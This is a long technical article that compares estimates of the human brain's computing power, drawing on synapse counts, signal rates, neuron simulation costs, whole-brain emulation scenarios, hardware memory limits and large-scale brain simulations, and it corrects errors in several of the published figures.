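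Researchers have so far mapped much smaller pieces of mammalian brain. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed from a patient with epilepsy, whose images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). Merkle used a brain volume of 1,350 cubic centimetres, or 1.35 million cubic millimetres, so images of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.5 × 10^22 bits. This is close to his estimate, though the date he predicted was far too early.

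The cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 150 million synapses. Multiplying this density by the brain's volume of 1.35 million cubic millimetres gives about 2 × 10^14 synapses. The calculation treats the whole brain as cortex, although much of its volume is white matter, bundles of axons with very few synapses.

Another method is to multiply the average number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, throwup238 divided the 150 million synapses by the sample's 57,000 cells to get 2,632 synapses per neuron, then multiplied by 100 billion neurons to get 2.6 × 10^14 for the brain. The total is reasonable only because two errors cancel. The first was to count every cell as a neuron. Most are glia or belong to blood vessels, and only about 16,000 are neurons, so the average is about 9,400 synapses per neuron. The second was to apply an average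 from the cortex to the whole brain, where most neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only a few synapses each. Multiplying 9,400 by the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 1.5 × 10^14, about 8 percent less than the 164 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the neocortex.

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found signs of the same confusion in a Wikipedia article, which gave an average of 7,000 synapses per neuron for the whole brain. The article's source appears to have meant only the 20 billion neurons it counted in the neocortex. At that average, those neurons would have 1.4 × 10^14 synapses, whereas all 86 billion neurons in the brain would have 6 × 10^14. Wikipedia gave a range of 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 synapses for an adult and a figure of 10^15 for a three-year-old. Many estimates of computing speed use 10^15, which by these figures suits a small child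 better than an adult.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 500 million synapses. A human brain with that density throughout would have about 7 × 10^14 synapses. Even using mouse data instead of human data changes the total by less than a factor of four, so the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 looks reliable.

### How many strengths a synapse can have

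Electron micrographs also show the size of each synapse, and larger synapses are generally stronger. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how many different strengths a synapse can have. They reconstructed every axon, dendrite and synapse in a piece of tissue the size of a red blood cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. About 10 percent of the time, the news site Research Career reports, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Because the two synapses receive the same spikes and share a dendrite, they have had nearly the same history. Any difference in their sizes therefore indicates how precisely the brain controls synapse size.

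The two synapses in a pair differed by only about 8 percent on average, but the largest synapses in the sample were about 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit in that range. Specifying one of 26 values takes 4.7 bits, which is where Carlsmith's discussion of precision gets that figure.

A member of the team said in the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* that the measurements raised conservative estimates of the brain's memory tenfold, to at least a petabyte. That is hard to reconcile with the synapse counts, because storing a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than an adult brain is likely to have. At that rate, the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex would store about a tenth of a petabyte.

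The number of possible synapse strengths affects computing speed less than it affects memory. Adding a strength to a running total takes one operation whether there are 26 possible values or two. More possible values require numbers with more digits, but not more additions.

### Multiplying by a signal rate

Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second, counting each arriving impulse as one operation. The additions in his retina estimate seemed to him "intuitively more powerful" than these synapse operations. Taking all his methods together, he estimated the brain's raw computing power at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

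J. Storrs Hall made a similar count in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (human equivalent processing power). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections and 100 spikes per second to get 10^17. He then reduced the result to 10^16 because each number was a maximum and the brain, like other organs, does not work at full capacity all the time. The reduction should have been larger, since average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second are 100 to 1,000 times lower than the rate he used.

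Bostrom's calculation included a factor of 5 bits per signal and gave 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down to an upper bound of 10^17. His guess of 5 bits was close to the 4.7 that Bartol's team found 17 years later. However, including this factor gives a result in bits per second, which Bostrom called operations. If one operation can handle a whole weight, his other numbers give 5 × 10^16 operations per second.

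Bostrom also considered timing. A rate of 100 signals per second corresponds to time steps of 10 milliseconds, but whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive. He thought one-millisecond steps would be fine enough for all but a few special tasks, such as comparing sounds between the two ears. These shorter steps would require ten times as much computation in an unoptimized program. He left his total unchanged because he correctly believed that his other numbers were too high.

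*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives the highest recent estimate. Ma and Guo tested their theory, which treats groups of neurons as spheres that store information in repeating patterns of electrical activity, mainly on simulated groups of five or ten neurons. They calculated the brain's maximum computing power as 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s from the output of each spike, and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s from the amount of memory the brain could work on each second.

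The smaller of these maxima equals the counting formula's result for 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, 1,000 signals per second and two operations per signal. Read this way, the estimate assumes that every neuron constantly fires at its physical limit, which would take far more energy than the brain has. Ma and Guo also concede that their model of the brain is poorly suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the field needs a different measure.

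Carlsmith starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second implied by realistic firing rates. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to a running total, while a hundred would let a program track the signal's effect as it rises and fades over several milliseconds. His best guess for this general kind of brain model is about 10^15 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match human performance, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that those who agreed to talk may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

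### The origin of 10^19

No known publication derives 10^19 operations per second from electron micrographs, although people associate the figure with them. Merkle's plan for imaging the brain is the most likely candidate, because he knew the microscopy in detail and estimated the brain's speed in the same year. But the plan discusses speeds only for the computers that would analyse the images. He allowed 10,000 operations for each of the 1.3 × 10^21 image points, so finishing the analysis in three years would take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations per second.

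The counting formula can easily produce the number. The line below is a reconstruction rather than anyone's documented calculation:

10^15 synapses × 100 signals per second × 100 operations per signal = 10^19 operations per second

Electron micrographs could supply only the synapse count of 10^15. The signal rate would have to come from recordings of living neurons, and the figure of 100 operations per signal from a judgement about which details matter. Fine structure may suggest that a synapse is complicated, but it can't show how many operations each signal requires.

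Kurzweil published a derivation of 10^19 in 2005, using models of neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to reset after a spike, so it can fire at most 200 times per second. This gives 2 × 10^16 signals per second, which he rounded to about 10^16. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, because simulations seemed to need about that many to capture the complex interactions in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. The result was about 10^19 calculations per second, or 2 × 10^19 without the rounding. A different method, scaling up the Blue Brain project's simulation of cortex, also gives about 2 × 10^19.

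Kurzweil expected speeds of 10^14 to 10^16 to be enough for a machine to be as intelligent as a person, and he used 10^16 in his forecasts. His upper bound of 10^19 was for "uploading", his word for copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality into a computer. He thought this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. In an earlier interview, published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he counted the same hundred trillion connections, all computing at once, and reached 2 × 10^16 without the factor of a thousand.

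Kurzweil's rate is also a maximum. To show how much using maximum rates affects the estimates, the last column of the table repeats each calculation with 0.1 to 1 signals per second and the other numbers unchanged.

| | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Operations per second | The same at 0.1 to 1 signals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
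| Hall, before his reduction | 10^15 | 100 | 1 | 10^17 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Ma and Guo, lower maximum as reconstructed | 8.6 × 10^14 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, for uploading | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Reconstruction of 10^19 | 10^15 | 100 | 100 | 10^19 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

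The four estimates that use one to five operations per signal originally differ by a factor of more than 100. With realistic signaling rates, they all fall between 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. The same change lowers the two estimates of 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17, and the remaining gap between the two groups comes almost entirely from the number of operations per signal. The two higher estimates agree partly by chance, since Kurzweil used a tenth as many synapses as the reconstruction and ten times as many operations per signal.

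This correction assumes that the computer works on a synapse only when a signal arrives. Many simulation programs instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. A program that spends ten operations on each of 10^15 synapses every millisecond needs 10^19 operations per second, however rarely the neurons fire. This is probably the best argument for the 10^19 estimate, but it depends on the model. In a simple model, a signal's effect fades along a known curve, so the program can wait for the next spike and calculate in one step how much of the effect is left. If parts of a dendrite affect one another continuously, the program usually can't do this.

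### What a still image leaves out

An electron micrograph records the structure of dead tissue, so it cannot show how often a neuron fired, but it does give some clues to function. Merkle reported that most synapses in the cortex look like one of two types, and that in every case studied, one type excited the receiving neuron and the other inhibited it. He also cited work on sea snails in which a synapse looked different after training, in a way that matched its change in strength.

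A synapse's appearance is a poorer guide to its reliability. Synapses differ so widely in how often they respond to a spike that signals could flow very differently through the same wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy also reveals little about molecules, including which neurotransmitters a synapse uses, which receptors detect them, and where the membrane's ion channels are. These channels help determine how easily a neuron fires. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 types of ion channel.

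Researchers can recover some of this information by recording an animal's brain activity before slicing the brain. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired data as exceptionally rare, and even these datasets often lack molecular information. One alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, while keeping molecular labels in place.

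Researchers cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that there is therefore no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a given pattern of inputs into an output. Without that measurement, researchers cannot fully check whether a simpler model of the neuron would respond in the same way.

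The worm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring map can leave out much of what is needed to simulate a nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. Yet in 2020, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour its nervous system produces. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025, models based on the map could reproduce specific behaviours. Any modern computer can easily handle 302 neurons, so computing speed was never the obstacle. A synapse count can therefore indicate how large a computer to build, but it doesn't provide the information needed to program the simulation.

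### One operation per signal, or hundreds

The simplest useful model of a neuron only adds the weight of each arriving signal to a running total and fires when the total passes a threshold. Druckmann told Carlsmith that, learning aside, most people assume a single weight can capture a signal's immediate effect on the receiving neuron.

Bostrom defended this kind of simplification. He argued that neuroscientists can use any amount of computation to simulate one neuron because they want to model its chemistry and electricity in detail, but a machine that has to match the brain needs only the features of the neuron's response that affect how the whole network performs. He thought simple, standard units could probably replace neurons, since networks seemed able to work with many different kinds of unit. He also argued that the balance of neurotransmitters, though crucial to a working brain, does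 not add significantly to the count because it contains little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

Some evidence from biology also favours simple models. If a synapse fails to respond to nine spikes out of ten, the network can hardly depend on a delicate calculation at each one. As Kurzweil pointed out, much of a neuron's machinery keeps the cell alive, and a computer doesn't need to copy it. Researchers have also built models of the entire fruit fly brain from its wiring diagram, some using little more than weighted sums and thresholds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such models reproduce the known activity of particular circuits. But this is a limited test, and a fly's neurons may be easier to simplify than a human's.

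The most direct argument for more operations concerns dendrites. Their membranes contain channels that open at certain voltages, so two signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A running total cannot reproduce this effect. A more detailed program divides each dendrite into short segments and repeatedly recalculates each segment's voltage from its channels and neighbours. A faithful model of a neuron's shape needs roughly as many segments as the neuron has synapses. Even without segments, a program that uses one-millisecond steps and a few operations per step needs tens of operations to follow a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to fade.

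It is less clear how much of this detail affects what the brain can do. In a 2006 review, Andreas Herz and colleagues concluded that models with only a few segments per neuron can perform most of the computations that researchers have linked to a definite task, though some effects in dendrites may be exceptions. Few such links had been established, so the conclusion covers only a small part of what neurons may do.

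Learning adds operations because a program has to change the weights as well as use them. A simple rule adjusts the weight between two neurons according to when each fired, which takes a few operations per signal. Some far more detailed models track more than 30 chemical substances in a single synapse. If a program spent ten operations on each of 30 substances ten times a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would require 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 operations per second. Updating every millisecond would require a hundred times more. Models with a handful of changing quantities per synapse probably cover most of the changes that experimenters have observed, and they need far fewer operations.

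In a blog post comparing the brain with artificial neural networks, Dettmers (2015) argues that chemistry inside neurons adds several orders of magnitude to the brain's complexity. He writes that proteins process information even in neurons that are not firing, and that neurons change which genes are active as they handle everyday tasks. Counting synaptic signals misses both kinds of activity because both can occur without a spike.

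Simulating protein reactions could take far more computation than simulating changes in gene activity, however. Gene activity changes over minutes to hours. A program that updated 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons once a minute, with ten operations per gene, would need about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, no more than many estimates for synaptic signals alone. Protein reactions happen separately at every synapse, and some are fast. Dettmers's increase of several orders of magnitude therefore depends on whether the brain uses the quick, local details of those reactions or only their slower, combined effect.

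Neurons also release more than a hundred kinds of neuropeptide, small protein-like molecules that can diffuse well beyond a single synapse, and gases such as nitric oxide that pass through membranes. Because one release can affect many cells, a program might calculate it once for a whole neighbourhood. That would add few operations per signal, even if the chemicals have a large effect on behaviour. Carlsmith considered several such mechanisms, along with arguments that simpler models would be enough, and found the reasons to lower his range stronger than the reasons to raise it. Larson was more cautious, telling him that nobody knows how far neurons can be simplified and that planners should assume the worst case.

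Dendrites and simple learning rules can account for tens or perhaps hundreds of operations per signal. At 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, ten to a hundred operations per signal gives 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Reaching 10^19 at those rates would take between 10,000 and a million operations per signal, far more than even Kurzweil allowed. Modeling fast chemistry at every synapse or constantly recalculating detailed dendrites could require that many, but nobody has shown that the brain's abilities depend on either.

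## Estimates from computer simulations of neurons

Simulations offer a way to find out how many operations a computer needs for each signal, which can't be determined by counting synapses. Neuroscientists have written programs that reproduce the electrical activity of single neurons. Multiplying the number of operations such a program performs per second of simulated time by the number of neurons in a brain gives an estimate for the whole brain. The estimate can change by seven orders of magnitude or more depending on how much of a neuron the programmer chooses to include.

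### The cost of one neuron

The cheapest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It describes a cell with a single changing quantity, the voltage V across its membrane:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

Here I is the current from arriving signals, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the cell's resting voltage, and τ (tau) sets how slowly charge leaks away. Arriving signals push the voltage V up, and the leak pulls it back. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. A computer advances the equation in small time steps, each taking a few additions and multiplications. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this requires 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 per simulated second.

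In this model the spike is only a rule. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations in 1952 that produce the spike from its physical causes. They had measured currents through the membrane of a squid's giant axon, and they gave sodium, potassium and the leak separate terms:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the maximum conductance for one kind of current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the gates in the channels are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on the voltage, so the program must solve four linked equations at every step, including the one for the voltage itself. That takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. *The case for emulating insect brains using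 anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) uses a figure of 1.2 million operations per second for one such neuron.

The same paper scales this figure up incorrectly. It multiplies the 1.2 million by a separate estimate of 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly's whole network and gets 1.2 × 10^15. Both numbers are operations per second, so their product is not. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, so simulating them at 1.2 million operations per second each would take about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly 7,000 times less than the paper's result.

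Both kinds of model treat the neuron as a single point. To include its shape, modellers divide it into short segments, called compartments, and solve such equations for each one. The most detailed models have thousands of compartments. Two to five may be enough in many situations, for example to capture how a spike travels back from the cell body into the dendrites. In the 2025 emulation report, simulating a five-compartment neuron takes about 3.45 million operations per second, or 690,000 per compartment.

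The table multiplies each cost by 86 billion neurons. Its last row assumes that every compartment costs the same.

| Neuron model | Operations per simulated second, one neuron | 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4,000 to 40,000 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 3.45 million | 3 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 690 million | 6 × 10^19 |

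These totals leave out the synapses, which often require more computation than the neurons. They also depend on the simulation's time step. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich designed a model with only two variables that can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, including bursts of spikes. It needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps, about as many as an integrate-and-fire neuron, but hundreds or thousands with the fine steps used for accuracy. Studies comparing the models' efficiency have reached different conclusions, partly because they use different standards of accuracy.

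### Scaling up the Blue Brain project

In a 2005 note to his article, Bostrom based an estimate on the Blue Brain project, which the Swiss university EPFL and IBM had launched that year. The project planned to model a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, in detail. The model would have 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, joined by 10^7 to 10^8 synapses. The team intended to run it in real time on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

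He did not show the multiplication, but only one number of columns fits:

- one neuron: 22.8 × 10^12 / 10,000 = 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s
- a million columns, or 10^10 neurons: 10^6 × 22.8 × 10^12 = 2.28 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- ten million columns, or 10^11 neurons: 10^7 × 22.8 × 10^12 = 2.28 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Bostrom's article puts the brain at 10^11 neurons, so by that count the result should have been about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A million columns is closer to the size of the cortex alone, whose 16 billion neurons would need 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at the same rate per neuron.

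The lower figure may still be the better one for the whole brain, because most of the neurons it leaves out are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Dettmers describes them as having about four dendrites and 15 incoming synapses each, while a neuron in the planned column would have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A program would not need 2.28 billion operations per second to simulate a granule cell, since that is enough for about 3,300 compartments at 690,000 operations per second each.

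The figure of 22.8 × 10^12 is also the speed of the computer the project planned to use, not a measurement of the computing power the model needed. Running the model in real time would have taken less than this if the program left half the machine idle, and more if the program ran slower than real time.

Bostrom wrote that if the Blue Brain Project succeeded, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. The project aimed to complete the column within two to three years. It produced useful tools and data, but an essay on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 website reports that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The project ended in December 2024, according to a notice on *neurodamus-models*, a collection of its simulation software. Even a perfect column would not have provided that upper bound. It would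 have shown how much computing power is enough to reproduce the activity of 10,000 neurons, but a patch of cortex that size has no human abilities to test.

### Three levels of detail in 2008

Three years later, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of a human brain emulation at several levels of detail. AI Impacts reproduces three of their figures:

- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons
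- 10^22 FLOP/s for a model that also follows currents through the compartments and channels of each neuron
- 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that adds the changing concentrations of chemicals in the cell

The first figure is far above the 3 × 10^15 operations per second that 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons would need at most, so nearly all of the computation must go to something other than the neurons' own equations, presumably the synapses. Divided among 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the figure comes to 1,000 to 10,000 operations per second for each synapse.

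The second figure describes roughly the kind of model Blue Brain had planned, yet it is 500 times Bostrom's 2005 estimate. A factor of ten comes from the neurons missing from the earlier estimate. The other factor of 50 comes from assuming more computation per neuron. Dividing 10^22 among 86 billion neurons gives about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s each, compared with 2.28 × 10^9 in the Blue Brain plan. Two estimates that share an author and a level of detail can differ by almost three orders of magnitude because calling a model "detailed" doesn't specify the number of compartments or the length of a time step.

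### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the choice by specifying two models completely enough to count their operations. The simpler one, which they treat as a lower bound, has integrate-and-fire neurons, and each signal at a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The other, which they call moderately complex, has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Its synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram in which each synapse has a limited supply of resources that runs down with use and recovers over time. Later spikes in a rapid series therefore have less effect, as they do at many real synapses.

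For a human brain, the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives requirements of about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks the moderately complex scenario into its parts. The post's appendix, written mostly by the AI model Claude, takes the cost of each neuron and synapse from the report's data files:

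- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total. Each requires 80,000 operations per second because the program performs about eight operations on it in each of 10,000 time steps. It does this whether or not a signal has arrived, although a typical synapse receives about one signal per second or fewer. The total is close to the 10^19 associated with electron micrographs, but it comes from updating idle synapses rather than from any complexity visible in the tissue.

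An event-driven program avoids this waste by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. According to the post, each update in the Tsodyks-Markram model takes about 100 operations. If each synapse receives one signal per second, simulating the synapses takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulating the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a 44th of the original total. The post estimates that a real program would run 10 to 50 times faster than one that updates everything, allowing for the time it takes to track events and send them between chips.

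Zanichelli and colleagues write that the event-driven method lowers the requirement by several orders of magnitude even in the moderately complex scenario, but the numbers above imply a smaller saving for a human brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total could fall only about 47-fold even if the synapses needed no computation.

Neither scenario is an upper bound. Both omit glia and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. They also omit the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a brain emulated this way could not form new long-term memories. The post estimates that adding such learning would roughly double the computing and computer memory required, since most of the changes are slow enough to calculate only occasionally. Both scenarios also cover only running a finished model. Adjusting its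 parameters to match a real brain would take further computing, which Zanichelli and colleagues considered too variable to estimate.

### Memory and data transfer

Storing and moving data is a bigger hardware obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain than arithmetic. The program has to store the state of every synapse, fetch it from memory to change it, and pass spikes between chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how many H100 graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip common in AI data centres, the moderately complex scenario would need for each part of the simulation. An H100 performs 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s on this kind of work and has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 3 terabytes per second.

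| Requirement | Whole brain | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 16 bytes for each synapse | 2.7 × 10^15 bytes | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Reading every synapse 10,000 times per second | 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second | 9,000,000 |

Reading the data would take about 43 times as many chips as the arithmetic. According to the post, a program might avoid 90% of the reads by reusing data already close to the processor, but it would still need 900,000 chips. An event-driven program reads much less data but has to store the state of idle synapses. With storage as the limit, the post estimates that one emulation running in real time, including learning, would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s.

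In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schurmann (2020) examined the computational costs of simulating several kinds of neuron model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that they found memory speed and delays between chips to be important limits for all of the models, from single-point neurons to neurons with many compartments. These limits were tightest in large networks whose neurons each receive many connections.

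The gap has grown because engineers have improved computing speed faster than memory or the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues cite growth in peak computing speed of about 3 times every two years, compared with 1.6 times for memory speed and 1.4 times for the speed of links between chips. Over 20 years, those rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the computing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

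Some engineers have built neuromorphic chips, which keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do work mainly when spikes arrive. Hala Point, a machine with Intel's chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a 75th of the brain's neurons but less than a thousandth of its synapses. Such differences in design matter for estimates of the brain's computing speed because two machines with the same FLOP/s rating can differ greatly in how fast they run the same simulation.

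### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Researchers have already simulated networks the size of the human brain, though with very simple neurons and fewer synapses than the brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two such simulations in their 2025 survey.

| | Cerebellum model | Digital Twin Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion |
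| Machine | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 14,012 GPUs |
| Time to simulate one second | 578 seconds | 65 to 119 seconds |

Yamazaki and colleagues in Japan built the cerebellum model, published in 2021, from measurements of the thickness and cell density of the cerebellum's layers. They tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. In the simulation, the firing rate of the Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output neurons, varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 that biologists have observed in animals.

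The slowdown of this run is a poor measure of how much arithmetic it needed. The K computer could perform up to 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 6.5 × 10^18 operations in the 578 seconds the run took. If each of the model's 5.4 trillion synapses needed 80,000 operations per simulated second, as in the moderately complex scenario, the model would need 4.3 × 10^17 operations for one simulated second, about 7 percent of that capacity. Multiplying the computer's speed by its slowdown to estimate how much computation a brain requires would therefore mostly count unused capacity.

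Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China describe the larger run in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Its integrate-and-fire neurons had four types of synapse, and the memory of each GPU limited how many neurons it could hold. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the run, explains that all the GPUs had to wait for the slowest one before going on. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, and 119 seconds at an average of 30. The time less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled, so a large part of the work did not depend on the number of spikes.

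The team estimated the wiring from brain scans, which divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across. They used one type of scan to set the number of neurons in each cube, another to estimate how likely two cubes were to be connected, and a third to estimate how many connections stayed local. None of these scans can show which neuron connects to which. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simulated neurons had about 600 synapses each on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours at the speed Schons gives, 1/120 of real time.

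The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's brain scans during a visual task. The match was close in the regions where the team fed in the input, with a correlation above 0.98, and weaker across the cortex, at 0.75. The model could also predict to some extent how people rated the emotional content of pictures, with a correlation of 0.655. These comparisons are a weak test of the individual neurons, because each point in a brain scan averages the activity of many cells over several seconds, and many different networks could produce the same average.

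A 2014 simulation, whose effects Senk (2026) reviews, avoids the shortage of synapses by including every neuron and synapse beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Real circuits become less densely connected over larger areas, so this small patch already has the wiring density that is hardest to simulate, and engineers have competed to run it faster and with less energy. It gives a better measure of the computing resources each synapse needs than a whole-brain model with most of its synapses missing. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, compared with 20 for a mouse brain, and that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

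### Training a network to imitate one neuron

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to see how large an artificial network must be to copy it. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem started with a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, where pyramidal neurons are a main type of cell. They fed random patterns of signals into the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same signals.

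Copying the neuron model accurately took a network of five to eight layers, and one with seven layers of 128 units did well. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only if neurotransmitter arrives while the voltage nearby is already raised. The effect of one signal therefore depends on others close to it on the same branch. When the researchers removed these receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

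Carlsmith estimated that running the large network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The per-neuron figure is more than four times the 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s that the Blue Brain plan allowed for simulating a detailed neuron directly, so the network is unlikely to be the most efficient way to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. Multiplying by 10^11 also assumes that every granule cell needs as much computation as one of the largest cells in the cortex. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

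By 2026, researchers at the Hebrew University had used the method to define a score, the Functional Complexity Index, and applied it to models of human neurons. *FCI neuron TCNs*, their collection of networks, has twelve networks for each neuron model, three at each depth of one, two, three and seven layers. The three start from different random values to check that the result does not depend on them. The index is calculated from networks with three layers of 128 units, and a neuron scores higher if these networks copy it less accurately. Human pyramidal neurons scored higher than those of rats, mainly because human dendrites have more surface area and branch differently, and because human NMDA receptors have a stronger effect.

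This is evidence that human neurons do something more complicated with their inputs, but it does not imply that simulating them takes more computing. The index measures how well a network of fixed size copies each neuron, not how much more computing a better copy would take. In both projects, the networks also learned from neuron models rather than living cells, so they could not reproduce anything the models had left out.

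### Enough computing and necessary computing

A simulation that could do everything a person does would show that its computing speed is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. For example, the event-driven version of the 2025 scenario solves the same synapse equations with far fewer operations. Replacing the equations altogether might reduce the number of operations even more.

Existing simulations don't even show that a given computing speed is enough to match the brain, since none can do what a person does. Dettmers objects that brain simulations reproduce patterns of activity without anyone knowing what the patterns mean, and that they contain no memories. He would take the amount of computing a simulation uses seriously if, for instance, a model of the visual system did well on standard tests of image recognition. By that standard, the Digital Twin Brain run shows only how much computing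 one particular network used. The run's limitations don't show that a brain needs more computing either, because most of the network's wiring was a guess, and a faster computer would not have corrected it.

Dettmers nevertheless proposed a minimum of his own. He compared the neuron with a convolutional network, a type of artificial network that slides small grids of weights, or filters, over its input. In his model, the synapses supply the input and the branches of the dendrites act as the filter. This gives one of the highest published estimates:

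86 billion neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

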